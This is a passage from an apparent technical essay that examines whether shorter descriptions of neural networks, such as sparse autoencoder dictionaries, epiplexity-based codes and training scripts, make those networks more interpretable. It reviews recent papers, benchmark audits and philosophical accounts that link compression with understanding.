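The SAE's advantage here is speed, since decoding it takes 50,000 multiply-adds per token rather than 57 million. Leonid Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity takes speed into account by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

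Kt(x) = min over programs p that print x of (length of p + log₂ of the number of steps)

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure is computable in principle, because a program that runs long enough can no longer have the lowest total. But the penalty for running time is small. Doubling the running time adds one bit to the total, so decoding 1,100 times as slowly adds about ten. Sending the text and the network saves nearly 138 billion bits over 100 million tokens, so its total would still be far lower.

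Charles Bennett's logical depth (1988) measures the time, in steps, that a nearly shortest program takes to produce a string. A sequence of coin tosses is shallow because the best program just prints it. A simple repeating pattern is also shallow. A string is deep if it has a short description that takes a long computation to turn back into the string, as may be true of a trained network's weights. Logical depth distinguishes a description that is easy to use from one that the receiver needs a long computation to use. It can't serve as a score in practice, since calculating it would require finding a nearly shortest program.

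### Epiplexity

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi and colleagues set a hard limit on time. Let X be a random dataset and T the number of steps allowed. They consider only programs that can, within T steps, both draw a sample and calculate the probability of any given dataset. Among these, P* is the program that minimises

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

This is a two-part code with a time limit. The first term, the length of P*, is the epiplexity of X, which measures how much structure an observer can extract within that limit. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random to that observer.

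Older measures give different results for the encrypted numbers. A million bits generated from a random 256-bit seed have a Shannon entropy of only 256 bits. Levin's complexity is also small for any particular output, because the program can contain the seed. But P* has to be chosen before the seed is drawn, and no fast program can predict the output without the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial-time observers, such data have nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

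They also trained language models to predict cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule. Each row had 64 cells, and the models had to predict its state after 48 steps. With rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the models quickly learned to predict almost everything, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30, the models made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity was low. With rule 54, the models kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. All three rules have equally short programs, so the differences come from what a model can learn with limited computation.

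A checker can verify less about epiplexity than about description length. Any program that meets the time limit gives an upper bound on the sum of epiplexity and the remaining randomness, but not on either term alone. Suppose somebody submits a program of 100 bits that leaves 900 bits of randomness, while the best program has 300 bits and leaves 650. The submitted total of 1,000 is a valid upper bound on the optimal 950, but the apparent epiplexity is 100 when the true value is 300. The checker cannot rule out such an error without ruling out a better program. Finzi and colleagues' estimates therefore depend on how well they tune the networks they use as programs. Their theoretical guarantee that high-epiplexity data exist is also weak. Assuming that certain cryptographic functions exist, they prove only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length.

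Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for choosing training data, and using it to score explanations would be new. A time limit of one million multiply-adds per token would exclude the message that contains GPT-2 and admit the SAE, while a limit of 100 million would admit both. Someone still has to choose the limit. People would need a different limit from machines, because a person who did one multiply-add every ten seconds would need almost six days without a break to decode one token from the SAE.

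## Tests of whether better-compressing dictionaries are more interpretable

If one dictionary gives a shorter message than another at the same error, under all the accounting rules, its features may or may not be easier to interpret. The pen strokes selected on MNIST suggested that shorter messages come with more interpretable features, but nobody rated those strokes systematically. Researchers have since tested this on synthetic activations, where they know the true concepts because they chose them, and on language models, where they have to rely on substitute measures of interpretability. Most of them measure the rate by L0 rather than in bits.

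### When a mixed feature is the better code

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, start from activations that are sums of known concept directions v₁ to v_n. A list c of 0s and 1s records which concepts are present. For a dictionary with m features, they define polysemanticity as

P = (1/m) × sum over features i of (1 − largest cos²(dᵢ, v_ℓ) over all concepts ℓ)

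A feature that points along one concept adds nothing to the sum. If the concepts are perpendicular, a feature halfway between two of them adds 1/2, and an equal mixture of three adds 2/3. P measures only mixing, so a dictionary whose features were all copies of one concept would get a perfect score of 0.

Mencattini and colleagues then prove that requiring a lower P can't reduce the lowest rate achievable at a given distortion, or the lowest distortion achievable at a given rate. This is because a stricter limit on P leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from, and the best of a smaller set can't beat the best of the larger set that contains it. The increase in rate or distortion depends on the data and can be zero. They measure rate by L0 rather than in bits.

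For perfectly monosemantic dictionaries they also derive an exact relation:

D + R = E‖c‖₀

Here D is the mean squared error, R is L0, and the right-hand side is the average number of concepts present. The relation holds if the concept directions are perpendicular and of equal length, and each concept is either fully present or absent. It also requires that each feature fires only when its concept is present and then adds exactly that concept, and that no two features represent the same concept. Each concept present then either has an active feature, which adds 1 to the rate, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the squared error. The coefficients of real SAEs vary in size, so the sum isn't constant for them.

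A mixed feature can lower both terms at once. Take three concepts i, j and k and a dictionary with room for only two features. One option is to represent j and k and ignore i. The other is to represent k and add a feature for i and j together, which fires only when both are present. The second dictionary has the smaller error exactly when

p_ij + p_ijk > p_j + p_jk

where p_ij is the probability that i and j are present without k, and so on. The left side adds up the cases where j appears with i, and the right side those where j appears without i. The mixed feature therefore wins as soon as i is present in more than half of the cases where j is.

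A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Feature k is present on 20% of tokens, always alone. Feature j is present on 10% and feature i on 8%, including 6% where both are present. The last column gives the bits needed to send each feature's on-off state separately, which are not from the paper.

| Features in the dictionary | L0 | Squared error | Sum | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
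| j; k | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 1.19 |
| i and j mixed; k | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| i; j; k | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.59 |

With two features, the mixed dictionary is better by every measure in the table, and counting bits instead of active features doesn't change that. A third feature removes the error but takes more bits, so the error tolerance determines whether the monosemantic dictionary is chosen.

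Mencattini and colleagues stress that the probability of two concepts occurring together matters, not their correlation. In principle, two independent concepts that are each present 60% of the time would be worth mixing. But most concepts in text are surely present less than half the time, and for these the inequality above can hold only if i and j are positively correlated. The distinction therefore matters less in practice.

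They also trained SAEs on 20 synthetic concepts in six dimensions, with about 0.6 concepts present per sample. They varied the number of features allowed to fire from one to eight, varied the strength of a penalty on mixed features, and used seven random seeds. Stricter limits on P were associated with a higher rate, a higher error or both. Twenty directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the trade-off doesn't depend on the concepts being perpendicular. However, the experiment measures what trained SAEs achieved under a penalty, which may be worse than what the best dictionary with the same P could achieve.

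### Too few active features

The same pressure arises when a dictionary has room for every concept but is allowed to use too few at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One concept was positively correlated with the other four. They initialised an SAE with the correct dictionary, then trained it with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2. Even this small reduction made the features for the other four concepts absorb part of the correlated one. When the correlations were negative, the features absorbed a negative amount of it instead. They suggest that in a language model, a feature for French poetry might contain a nonsensical negative amount of "Harry Potter".

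A larger model had 50 perpendicular concepts in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with that L0 recovered all of them. With an L0 of 18, the SAE mixed some concepts but still learned many correct features, while with an L0 of 5, every feature mixed concepts. An SAE that started with an L0 of 2 never fully recovered, even after its L0 rose to 11 during training, whereas one that started at 20 and came down to 11 did.

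At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the usual plots of error against sparsity would lead researchers to discard a perfect SAE. They also prove that when an SAE's L0 is below the true L0, training moves it away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

Counting bits doesn't solve this problem. Both dictionaries have 50 features, five of them active, so the quick formula used for GPT-2 gives both the same length, 5 × (7 + 5.6) ≈ 63 bits. At an error tolerance of 3, the mixed dictionary qualifies with 63 bits, while the correct one has to activate more features to get its error low enough. A much stricter tolerance would exclude the mixed dictionary. Description length can therefore select the right features here, but only if the tolerance is low enough. In a language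 model, nobody knows how low that is, because nobody knows the true L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose finding the right L0 by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of dictionary directions and choosing the L0 at which this average is lowest. They use this measure because features that contain some of the same concepts point in similar directions. In the toy model, the minimum was at 11. In Gemma 2, the L0 they found this way coincided with the best results on sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can identify a known concept. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. If so, making those SAEs even sparser would make their features worse. The toy model suits this method because its true concepts are perpendicular, whereas related concepts in a language model may themselves have similar directions.

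In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) repeated the comparison at a more realistic scale. Their main synthetic model has 16,384 concepts, a few of them common and most rare. About two thirds belong to 128 trees in which a concept can be present only if its parent is. Good reconstruction again did not guarantee good features. L0 also controlled a trade-off between precision (firing only when the concept is present) and recall (firing whenever it is present). Since the synthetic activations are sums of concept directions by design, an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model.

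### An audit of interpretability scores

Nobody can calculate P for a real language model, so researchers use scores such as those in SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for SAEs. In its automated interpretability test, one language model writes a label for a feature, and another uses the label to predict where the feature fires.

Mencattini and colleagues tested which of these scores could be measuring polysemanticity. They took published SAEs for Gemma and looked for pairs in which SAE A had no more active features and no more error than SAE B, and was lower on at least one of the two. They infer from their theorem that A should be at least as polysemantic as B. They call a pair a violation if a score rates A as less polysemantic than B. A perfect score would have no violations, and a random one would have violations in 50% of pairs.

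| SAEBench score | Violations, TopK SAEs | Violations, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge by switching off features) | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Feature splitting | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | 0.71 |

TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients, while ReLU SAEs use a penalty to keep most coefficients at zero. On ReLU SAEs, every score except splitting had more violations than expected by chance. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that none of the scores clearly tracks polysemanticity and that the compute-intensive automated interpretability score is the most misleading.

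Their numbers also support nearly the opposite conclusion. In 89% of the TopK pairs and 99% of the ReLU pairs, the SAE with the lower rate and distortion got the better interpretability score. Anyone who trusted the score would take this as strong evidence that SAEs that compress better are more interpretable. (This assumes that Mencattini and colleagues reversed the scores for which higher is better, as their definition of a violation requires.)

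The theorem doesn't settle which reading is right, because it is about the best dictionary within given limits on rate and distortion. SAE A also meets B's limits, so the best dictionary within those limits is at least as good as A, as the theorem requires. If A is less polysemantic than B, it follows only that B isn't the best dictionary within its limits. The test would be valid if every SAE had the lowest polysemanticity possible within its limits, but ordinary training doesn't optimize for that.

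The proof also never uses the definition of P, so it would still work if P were the number of features whose index is prime. A perfect measure of polysemanticity could therefore have many violations among trained SAEs, and a meaningless one could have few. Mencattini and colleagues describe their criterion as necessary but not sufficient for a good score, but it isn't necessary for pairs of ordinarily trained SAEs.

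The more favourable reading also has weaknesses. An SAE with a lower L0 can have a longer description. By the quick formula, an SAE with 60 of 400,000 features active needs about 1,537 bits per token, while the GPT-2 SAE with 65 of 25,000 active needs about 1,405. The pairs also overlap, since 20 SAEs are enough to form 190 pairs, so they are much weaker evidence than 190 separate comparisons. Most importantly, this reading depends on whether the automated score measures interpretability.

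### What the scores can distinguish

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds to see how much each SAEBench score changed. Automated interpretability averaged 0.839, and two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by 0.016 before he would call the difference reliable. Targeted probe perturbation switches off features linked to a concept and measures the damage to classifiers. For one version of it, the average was 0.094 and the required difference was 0.083.

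A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked some of the scores against SAEs trained on the synthetic concepts of *SynthSAEBench*, but he couldn't check automated interpretability this way because those concepts have no meaning that a language model could describe. So nobody has checked the automated interpretability score, which had the most striking result in the Gemma audit, against known concepts at this scale.

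Chanin also scored SAEs at many points during training and expected a good score to rise. Two scores clearly fell instead, and he advises against using them. This standard conflicts with Mencattini and colleagues' criterion. If an SAE's L0 stays fixed while its error falls, the later version has lower distortion at the same rate. A good score should then rate the later version as better by Chanin's standard, but never as less polysemantic by theirs. Both standards assume an answer to whether better compression goes with better features, so neither can help settle that question. Chanin's tests of repeatability and of agreement with known concepts don't have this problem.

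Small differences between SAEs are especially hard to measure. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The rankings from different scores were almost independent, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a set of very different SAEs. A researcher who compared two similar dictionaries on a single score could therefore find, largely by chance, that the one with the shorter description was either more interpretable or less.

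### Random networks and random directions

A score that reflects what a network has learned should drop when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. These SAEs did about as well as SAEs for trained transformers on sparsity, reconstruction and automated interpretability.

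Even a random network turns different tokens into different activations, and text is full of regularities, so a feature can fire on one word and be easy to label whether or not the network can use that word for anything. Voita and Titov similarly found plenty of information about parts of speech when they probed a layer with random weights.

The control makes a good score weaker evidence of a good explanation. A dictionary may compress the activations well and have clear labels because the text is structured, yet leave out what the network learned to do with the text. Compression and interpretability could still be linked, since shorter descriptions could be easier to label in both kinds of network.

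*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar control to the SAE itself, keeping parts of it at random values while training the rest on a real language model. These baselines scored about 0.69 on sparse probing, close to the 0.72 of fully trained SAEs. The exact directions therefore seem to matter little for this test. A probe picks the most useful features out of thousands, and a large random dictionary contains many to choose from. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that training discovers the directions the network uses.

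### Similar compression, different features

Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds can learn quite different dictionaries, even if their L0 and error are nearly equal. Their description lengths would then be nearly or exactly equal too, giving a researcher little or no basis for choosing between them. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspect that the encoder is partly responsible for these differences, because errors in its quick estimates of the coefficients affect how training updates the dictionary. Their method, ConSDL, instead searches for good coefficients separately for each activation.

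The first tests used synthetic data with 768 dimensions and about 60 active directions per sample. With 3,072 true directions, all equally common, a TopK SAE found them almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. With about 9,000 true directions, the similarity fell to 0.23, although the SAE still explained 40% of the variance. ConSDL recovered the directions nearly perfectly in all 16 settings tested, including those with many directions or very unequal frequencies.

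One of their checks also shows how much measured rate and distortion can depend on the encoder. They kept the TopK SAE's dictionary of 3,072 directions fixed and recalculated the coefficients for each sample, still with 60 active. Explained variance rose from 81% to 92%, so the encoder had caused more than half of the unexplained variance.

Across the synthetic settings, methods that gave similar dictionaries from different seeds also came closer to the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for coefficients. Choi and colleagues therefore use agreement between seeds as a substitute for closeness to the true dictionary in real models. On two vision models and two small language models, ConSDL reached an average agreement of 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for coefficients. These are 18% and 36% above the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 2% and 13% above the best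 SAE on each measure.

Reconstruction and sparse probing performance stayed at similar levels, so the dictionaries became more reproducible with hardly any change in how well they compressed the activations at a given L0. Agreement across seeds can also be misleading, because a version of ConSDL without its penalty on similar features agreed slightly better but had thousands of duplicate features.

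Dictionaries with equal L0 and error can also preserve different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, gives an example with two coordinates. One reconstruction damages the first coordinate, and another damages the second by the same amount. A linear classifier that relies on one of the coordinates works better with the reconstruction that does not damage it.

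Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra penalty for changing what linear classifiers could predict from the activations, measured after refitting each classifier to the reconstruction. In three pairs of runs, the penalty reduced this change by 10.6 to 11.4% compared with ordinary SAEs. The reconstruction error was practically the same, and L0 was about 31 for both. Deshpande didn't measure description lengths, but the quick formula gives around 650 bits per token for both kinds of SAE.

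The gain didn't make concepts easier to find in individual features. In a matched pair of SAEs for another small model, Pythia-160M, probes limited to five features did very slightly worse with the new method. When Deshpande put the GPT-2 reconstructions back into the network, accuracy on a task that requires choosing the right name was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary SAEs. A dictionary can therefore be better than another with the same rate and error for refitted classifiers, but worse for the network's own later layers.

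An average over features can hide further differences. Zhang and Wang found lower scores for dominant features, which contribute the largest shares of the total activation. Across more than 600 SAEs, their judge ranked passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and was absent in two of the seven SAE architectures. But a plain average gives dominant features no extra weight, even though they matter most for any explanation built from the dictionary.

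Lower L0 usually went with higher dominance, as it did in 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture in GPT-2. Zhang and Wang ask whether stronger sparsity separates concepts or mainly concentrates activation in a few features that still mix concepts.

In the median SAE, dominant features also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a feature for "the" and a feature for possessives such as "whose" had similar directions (cosine similarity 0.74). They fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only seven times together. Adding either direction to the activations changed the network's outputs in nearly the same way. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, because one direction is spread over several features that fire in different contexts.

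A bit count can penalise sharding that leaves L0 unchanged. Suppose two features that each fire on 0.5% of tokens, and never together, replace one that fires on 1%. L0 stays the same, but the on-off states take 0.091 bits per token instead of 0.081, so a bit count would favour the single feature unless the split improved the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang didn't test whether choosing SAEs by description length reduces sharding.

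### What a decisive experiment would compare

An experiment to settle the question would compare dictionaries with the same error but different description lengths. Researchers would train them on the same activations, with several widths, sparsities and random seeds, and then tune them to the same error tolerance on new text. They would need to match both squared error and damage to the network's predictions, since Deshpande's SAEs matched on one measure could differ on another. Description length should be the size of an actual encoded file that includes the dictionary, with the dictionary's bits spread over a stated number of tokens. The same search procedure should find the coefficients for every dictionary, so that differences between encoders aren't mistaken for differences between dictionaries.

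The raters shouldn't know which dictionary a feature comes from. They would predict its activity on new passages, including some chosen to be confusing, from labels of equal length. Sampling features by dominance as well as at random would show whether a good average hides bad features among the dominant ones. Language-model raters would need to score each dictionary repeatedly. Given the noise that Chanin measured for automated interpretability, a standard calculation suggests that about ten scorings per dictionary would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.005. Differences between training seeds would add to that noise.

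Researchers should run the same procedure first on synthetic activations, where they can check the raters' preferred dictionary against the true concepts, and then on a trained network and a copy with random weights. If shorter descriptions got better ratings in the trained network but not in the random copy, the link would depend at least partly on what the network learned. If the link were equally strong in both, the structure of the text could explain it. Repeating the comparison at several tolerances would show whether the ranking reverses, as it can in the toy models when the tolerance is loose enough to admit mixed features.

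## Whether a short description amounts to understanding

In most of the tests described so far, a person or a language model used an explanation to predict something, such as which passages activate a feature. Researchers want more than this from understanding. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as evaluating, predicting and controlling a network's behaviour by studying its internal computations.

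A person can have some of these abilities without the others, even with the small network that finds the largest of four numbers. Someone who knows only its task can predict 99.92% of its answers. Someone who also knows that its attention head copies large numbers, but is unreliable below about seven, can predict some of the failures. To change the behaviour on purpose, a researcher has to know which weights do the copying. An engineer with a printout of all the weights could calculate the network's answer to any input and the effect of any change, but couldn't keep the calculation in mind.

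Knowledge of a mechanism also comes in degrees. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, distinguishes algorithms from the programs that implement them, using the example of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version of the method repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Another takes the remainder after division without specifying how to compute it. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but some programs implement only the remainder version. The remainder version is shorter and describes more programs, but a reader learns less from it about how any one of them works.

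### The explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect criteria for good explanations from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They say a valid mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, give a step-by-step causal chain without gaps, and make testable predictions. Researchers can then compare valid explanations by their virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three of these the most important: simplicity, success on data that nobody had when the explanation was formed, and being hard to vary.

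Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three senses of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness is its length in bits, and complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. A table of encrypted numbers does badly on conciseness but well on complexity, because a short program generates it. In these terms, Ayonrinde and colleagues replaced L0, a measure of parsimony, with a measure of conciseness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right definition of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

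An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit increases

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k is a measure of complexity. If k is the length of E in bits, this is the two-part code length with a minus sign. An explanation is then hard to vary if no small edit shortens the total message.

Another virtue, co-explanation, is also expressed in bits. It measures how much better an explanation predicts several observations together than one at a time. Suppose ten sentences come from one document, and the explanation is that the document is entirely in English or entirely in French, with equal probability. Predicting the language of each sentence separately takes ten bits, while predicting all ten together takes one, so the co-explanation is nine bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods, including SAEs and circuits, do badly on the related virtue of unification, because researchers usually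 explain one feature or one task at a time.

### The case for compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi base the link between compression and understanding on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019). According to the summary in Queloz and Beckmann's *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), Wilkenfeld holds that a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she has a representation, and a process for using it, that together generate useful information about the phenomenon from a shorter description.

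Queloz and Beckmann defend the weaker claim that compression is a consequence of understanding. They define understanding as having a mental model of how the parts of a domain are related. Such a model makes it possible to predict data from the domain, and also to compress it, because data that can be predicted doesn't have to be stored separately. Their main example is planetary motion. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets over two decades, Johannes Kepler summarised the records in three laws, and Isaac Newton derived such patterns from laws that also cover moons, comets and falling objects. Each set of laws shortened the description and improved the predictions.

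They express the goal of forming such a model as minimising

L(future data | M) + λ × L(M)

where M is the model and λ is the weight on its simplicity. At λ = 1, this is the MDL principle, except that the data lie in the future. Part of their argument concerns why people should want a larger λ. People have to remember a model and work with it in their heads, demonstrate it to others who must decide whether to trust them, and teach it. A system that only has to predict well faces none of these pressures, so Queloz and Beckmann expect neural networks to have what they call opaque understanding, which is accurate but too complicated to communicate.

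A larger λ would also correct MDL's weak penalty on long written explanations. In the earlier example, a small gain in recall offset about 80 extra words. At λ = 100, it would offset less than one. But Queloz and Beckmann let λ depend on the purpose of the inquiry, with a high value for a physicist looking for a unifying law and a lower one for an ethnographer, so their account gives no value for neural networks.

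One objection to equating compression with understanding is that a program that makes zip files compresses a text without understanding it. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program does exploit structure, since it finds repeated strings and common symbols. Researchers have turned such a compressor into a crude text generator. However, the structure it exploits is in the text, not in what the text is about. Similarly, a stenographer could shorten Brahe's records by abbreviating common terms, but this would not help predict where Venus will be next month. The same data can therefore be compressed using very different structures, so it matters which structure a short description captures.

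Queloz and Beckmann also discuss a case in which the shorter system is harder to use. All the connectives of elementary logic, such as "and", "or" and "if", can be defined from a single one, "not both". This makes the list of basic symbols as short as possible, but "A if and only if B" then takes twelve letters instead of two. They answer that the total length includes the formulas people write as well as the list of symbols, so the longer formulas outweigh the shorter list. This answer works because the inconvenience shows up as extra symbols, so it doesn't apply to a description that is short in total but takes a long calculation to use.

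### A training script as an explanation

A network's weights result from running a training program on data, starting from random numbers that a seed determines. Anyone with the program, the data and the seed can therefore recreate the weights exactly, provided the hardware and software always round the same way.

The network that finds the largest of four numbers is a convenient case because its training data follow a rule. If its attention head is as wide as the rest of the network, it has 8,320 weights:

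- 64 × 32 = 2,048 for the embeddings of the numbers
- 4 × 32 = 128 for their positions
- 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096 for attention
- 32 × 64 = 2,048 for the output

At 32 bits each, the weights take about 266,000 bits. A training script of 100 lines, with 40 characters per line and 8 bits per character, takes 32,000 bits, and a seed takes 256. The script can generate the training examples itself by drawing random sequences of numbers and labelling each with its largest number, so no data has to be sent. The script and seed therefore recreate the weights exactly, using about an eighth as many bits.

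A description of the mechanism can't compress the weights as much as the script does. If a researcher's account of attention and copying predicted 90% of the variance of the weights, the formula for normally distributed numbers gives a saving of ½ log₂ 10 ≈ 1.66 bits per weight, or about 13,800 bits in total. The remaining 252,000 bits would encode accidental details that differ from one training run to the next. The script reproduces these details from the seed, but someone who has read only the script doesn't know that the network has a head that favours large numbers, that it copies them, or that it fails on small ones.

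The comparison changes if the receiver accepts an error of 10% of the variance, because the best code for the weights then needs at most 13,800 bits, less than half the length of the script. But this only helps for very small networks. A version of the network ten times as wide would have about 452,000 weights and could need 750,000 bits at the same tolerance, while the script would be one character longer.

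For a language model, whether a training script is a shorter description than the weights depends on whether the receiver already has the training text. At 16 bits per weight, the 67 million weights of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed take 1.07 billion bits. A 32,000-bit script is more than 30,000 times shorter, but it is enough only if the receiver has the text in the right order. Otherwise, the sender must send the text too. Even if the sender compressed it with the trained model itself, each token would take about 3.9 bits, so 275 million tokens would need as many bits as the weights, and language models usually train on far more text than that.

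*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) contains a theorem that the least complex explanation with zero error has exactly the Kolmogorov complexity of the model. A network's training script, plus a few lines that run the trained network, is a program that computes the model without error, so its length is an upper bound on that complexity, up to an additive constant. An explanation can therefore be perfect in this sense without describing how the network works.

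### Whether the recipe is what we understand

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same contrast. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that researchers understand the code, since they can teach it and adapt it to new tasks. They think this is the best understanding of neural networks available for now, and that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains learn.

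Lillicrap and Kording consider a compact description necessary for understanding, at least so far. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for the board game Go. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks for recognising objects are more like Go, because most of the information in them comes from a complicated world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and nobody could derive such facts from a general principle. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) includes a formal version of this point. If a model reproduces the true distribution of its data exactly, a complete and faithful explanation of the model can't be shorter than the Kolmogorov complexity of that distribution.

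The recipe supports some kinds of understanding better than others. An engineer who has it can retrain the network to find out what different training data would do, but can't use it to find the weights that store one fact or to predict which inputs the network will get wrong. Barez and colleagues similarly say that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

Lillicrap and Kording also propose a test for a better kind of description, an "intermediate language" between code and weights. A useful one would let people write a good network directly, without training it. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports an experiment close to this test, with the language model Astra as the writer. Astra did best on simple video games that can be played well with a few rules, such as moving under the ball. It then had to write a network for recognising handwritten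 digits in a single reply, without tools or access to the images. A network of this design reaches 96.7% accuracy when trained, and comparing each image with the average image of every digit gives 82.0%. Astra's networks did better than chance but worse than both. They recognised 74 to 86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17 to 23% of the 9s. The results fit Lillicrap and Kording's distinction between tasks with a short set of rules and tasks without one, although a person with a better intermediate language might be able to do what Astra couldn't.

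### Ways to exclude the script

One reply to the counterexample is to count the time it takes to decode a description. This excludes the training scripts of large language models, which take an enormous amount of computation to run, but it is less effective for the small network. If that network was trained once on each of 420,000 sequences, the standard estimate is about 84 billion operations, 1,700 times fewer than the brute-force proof of its accuracy requires. A machine would finish in a fraction of a second. A limit strict enough to exclude the small network's script would have to reflect how much a person can calculate, and nobody has measured that for this purpose.

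Another reply is that an explanation must describe the parts of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's validity conditions seem to require this, which would rule out the training script, because the optimiser and the training data aren't inside the network. But a longer script can get around the conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept as valid what they call the straightforward explanation, which lists every step of the network's calculation on an input. They don't consider it a good explanation, mainly because it doesn't compress the weights at all. With a few extra lines, the training script could print this list for any input once training is done. The printed explanation is about the network, refers to its real parts, follows the causal chain and makes testable predictions. It is long in bits, but the program that generates it is short, so it counts as simple in the third of their senses.

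Being hard to vary is a virtue the script lacks only if the researcher wants to explain the network's behaviour and not its exact weights. Changing one digit of the seed changes every weight, so the script is extremely hard to vary as a description of these particular weights. It is easy to vary as an explanation of why the network answers correctly, because the 151 networks trained from different seeds were nearly all equally accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's other criticisms of the straightforward explanation still apply to the script, which treats every input separately, uses no general law and gives the reader no new predictions.

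The most reliable reply is to fix the language of explanations in advance and exclude any instruction to train or run a network. For example, a description that may only add up dictionary directions can't contain a training script. But whether a short description amounts to understanding then depends mostly on the choice of language. A bit count can rank descriptions within a language, but the language itself has to be chosen because people find its descriptions easier to understand.

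### The cost of parts and the cost of interpreting them

Gauderis and colleagues include this second consideration in the score itself. They represent a model as a diagram in which boxes stand for components and wires for the information that passes between them. Each box has a function, such as multiplication by a particular matrix. The length of an explanation then has two parts:

L = L_rep + L_int

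The representation cost, L_rep, is the number of bits needed to describe the diagram and the function in every box, and it depends only on the model and the code. The interpretation cost, L_int, is the number of bits needed to connect those functions to concepts the reader already has, so it varies from reader to reader. Gauderis and colleagues don't give a way to measure L_int, but they prove that the sum of the two costs is an upper bound on the length of the shortest version of the explanation.

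Their worked example is a linear classifier that receives 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16:

| Decomposition | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| A shared box that feeds an animal box and a colour box | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, but the colour box no longer reads the shared box | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

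Each step shortens the description, and the last one separates animals from colours. The steps leave the classifier's output unchanged only if the weights they remove had no effect.

Gauderis and colleagues don't list a description that is shorter by the same accounting. In the last row, only the animal box uses the formerly shared box. Both boxes are linear, so a single matrix with 2 × 32 = 64 weights can replace their 136 weights. The resulting diagram has a total of seven boxes and wires and 128 weights, and takes 1,136 bits. It computes the same scores but leaves out an intermediate step. If the network does calculate that step, the shortest diagram gets the mechanism wrong even though it describes the behaviour correctly. Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation to reproduce each component, which would rule out this omission if the starting diagram already contained the step, but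 not if it were a single box.

### The parsimony criterion and explanatory optimism

Gauderis and colleagues call a change to the diagram compressive if it lowers L_rep without changing what the model computes. Such a change may make the parts harder to interpret. Their parsimony criterion is that the new diagram gives a better explanation if and only if

decrease in L_rep ≥ increase in L_int

In the last step of the table, L_rep falls by 80 bits. At 10 bits per word, the change is an improvement if the reader needs no more than eight extra words to interpret the parts. This criterion follows from the definition, because it only rearranges the condition that the new total is no larger than the old one. Both totals are upper bounds, so a lower total doesn't prove that the shortest possible explanation has become shorter.

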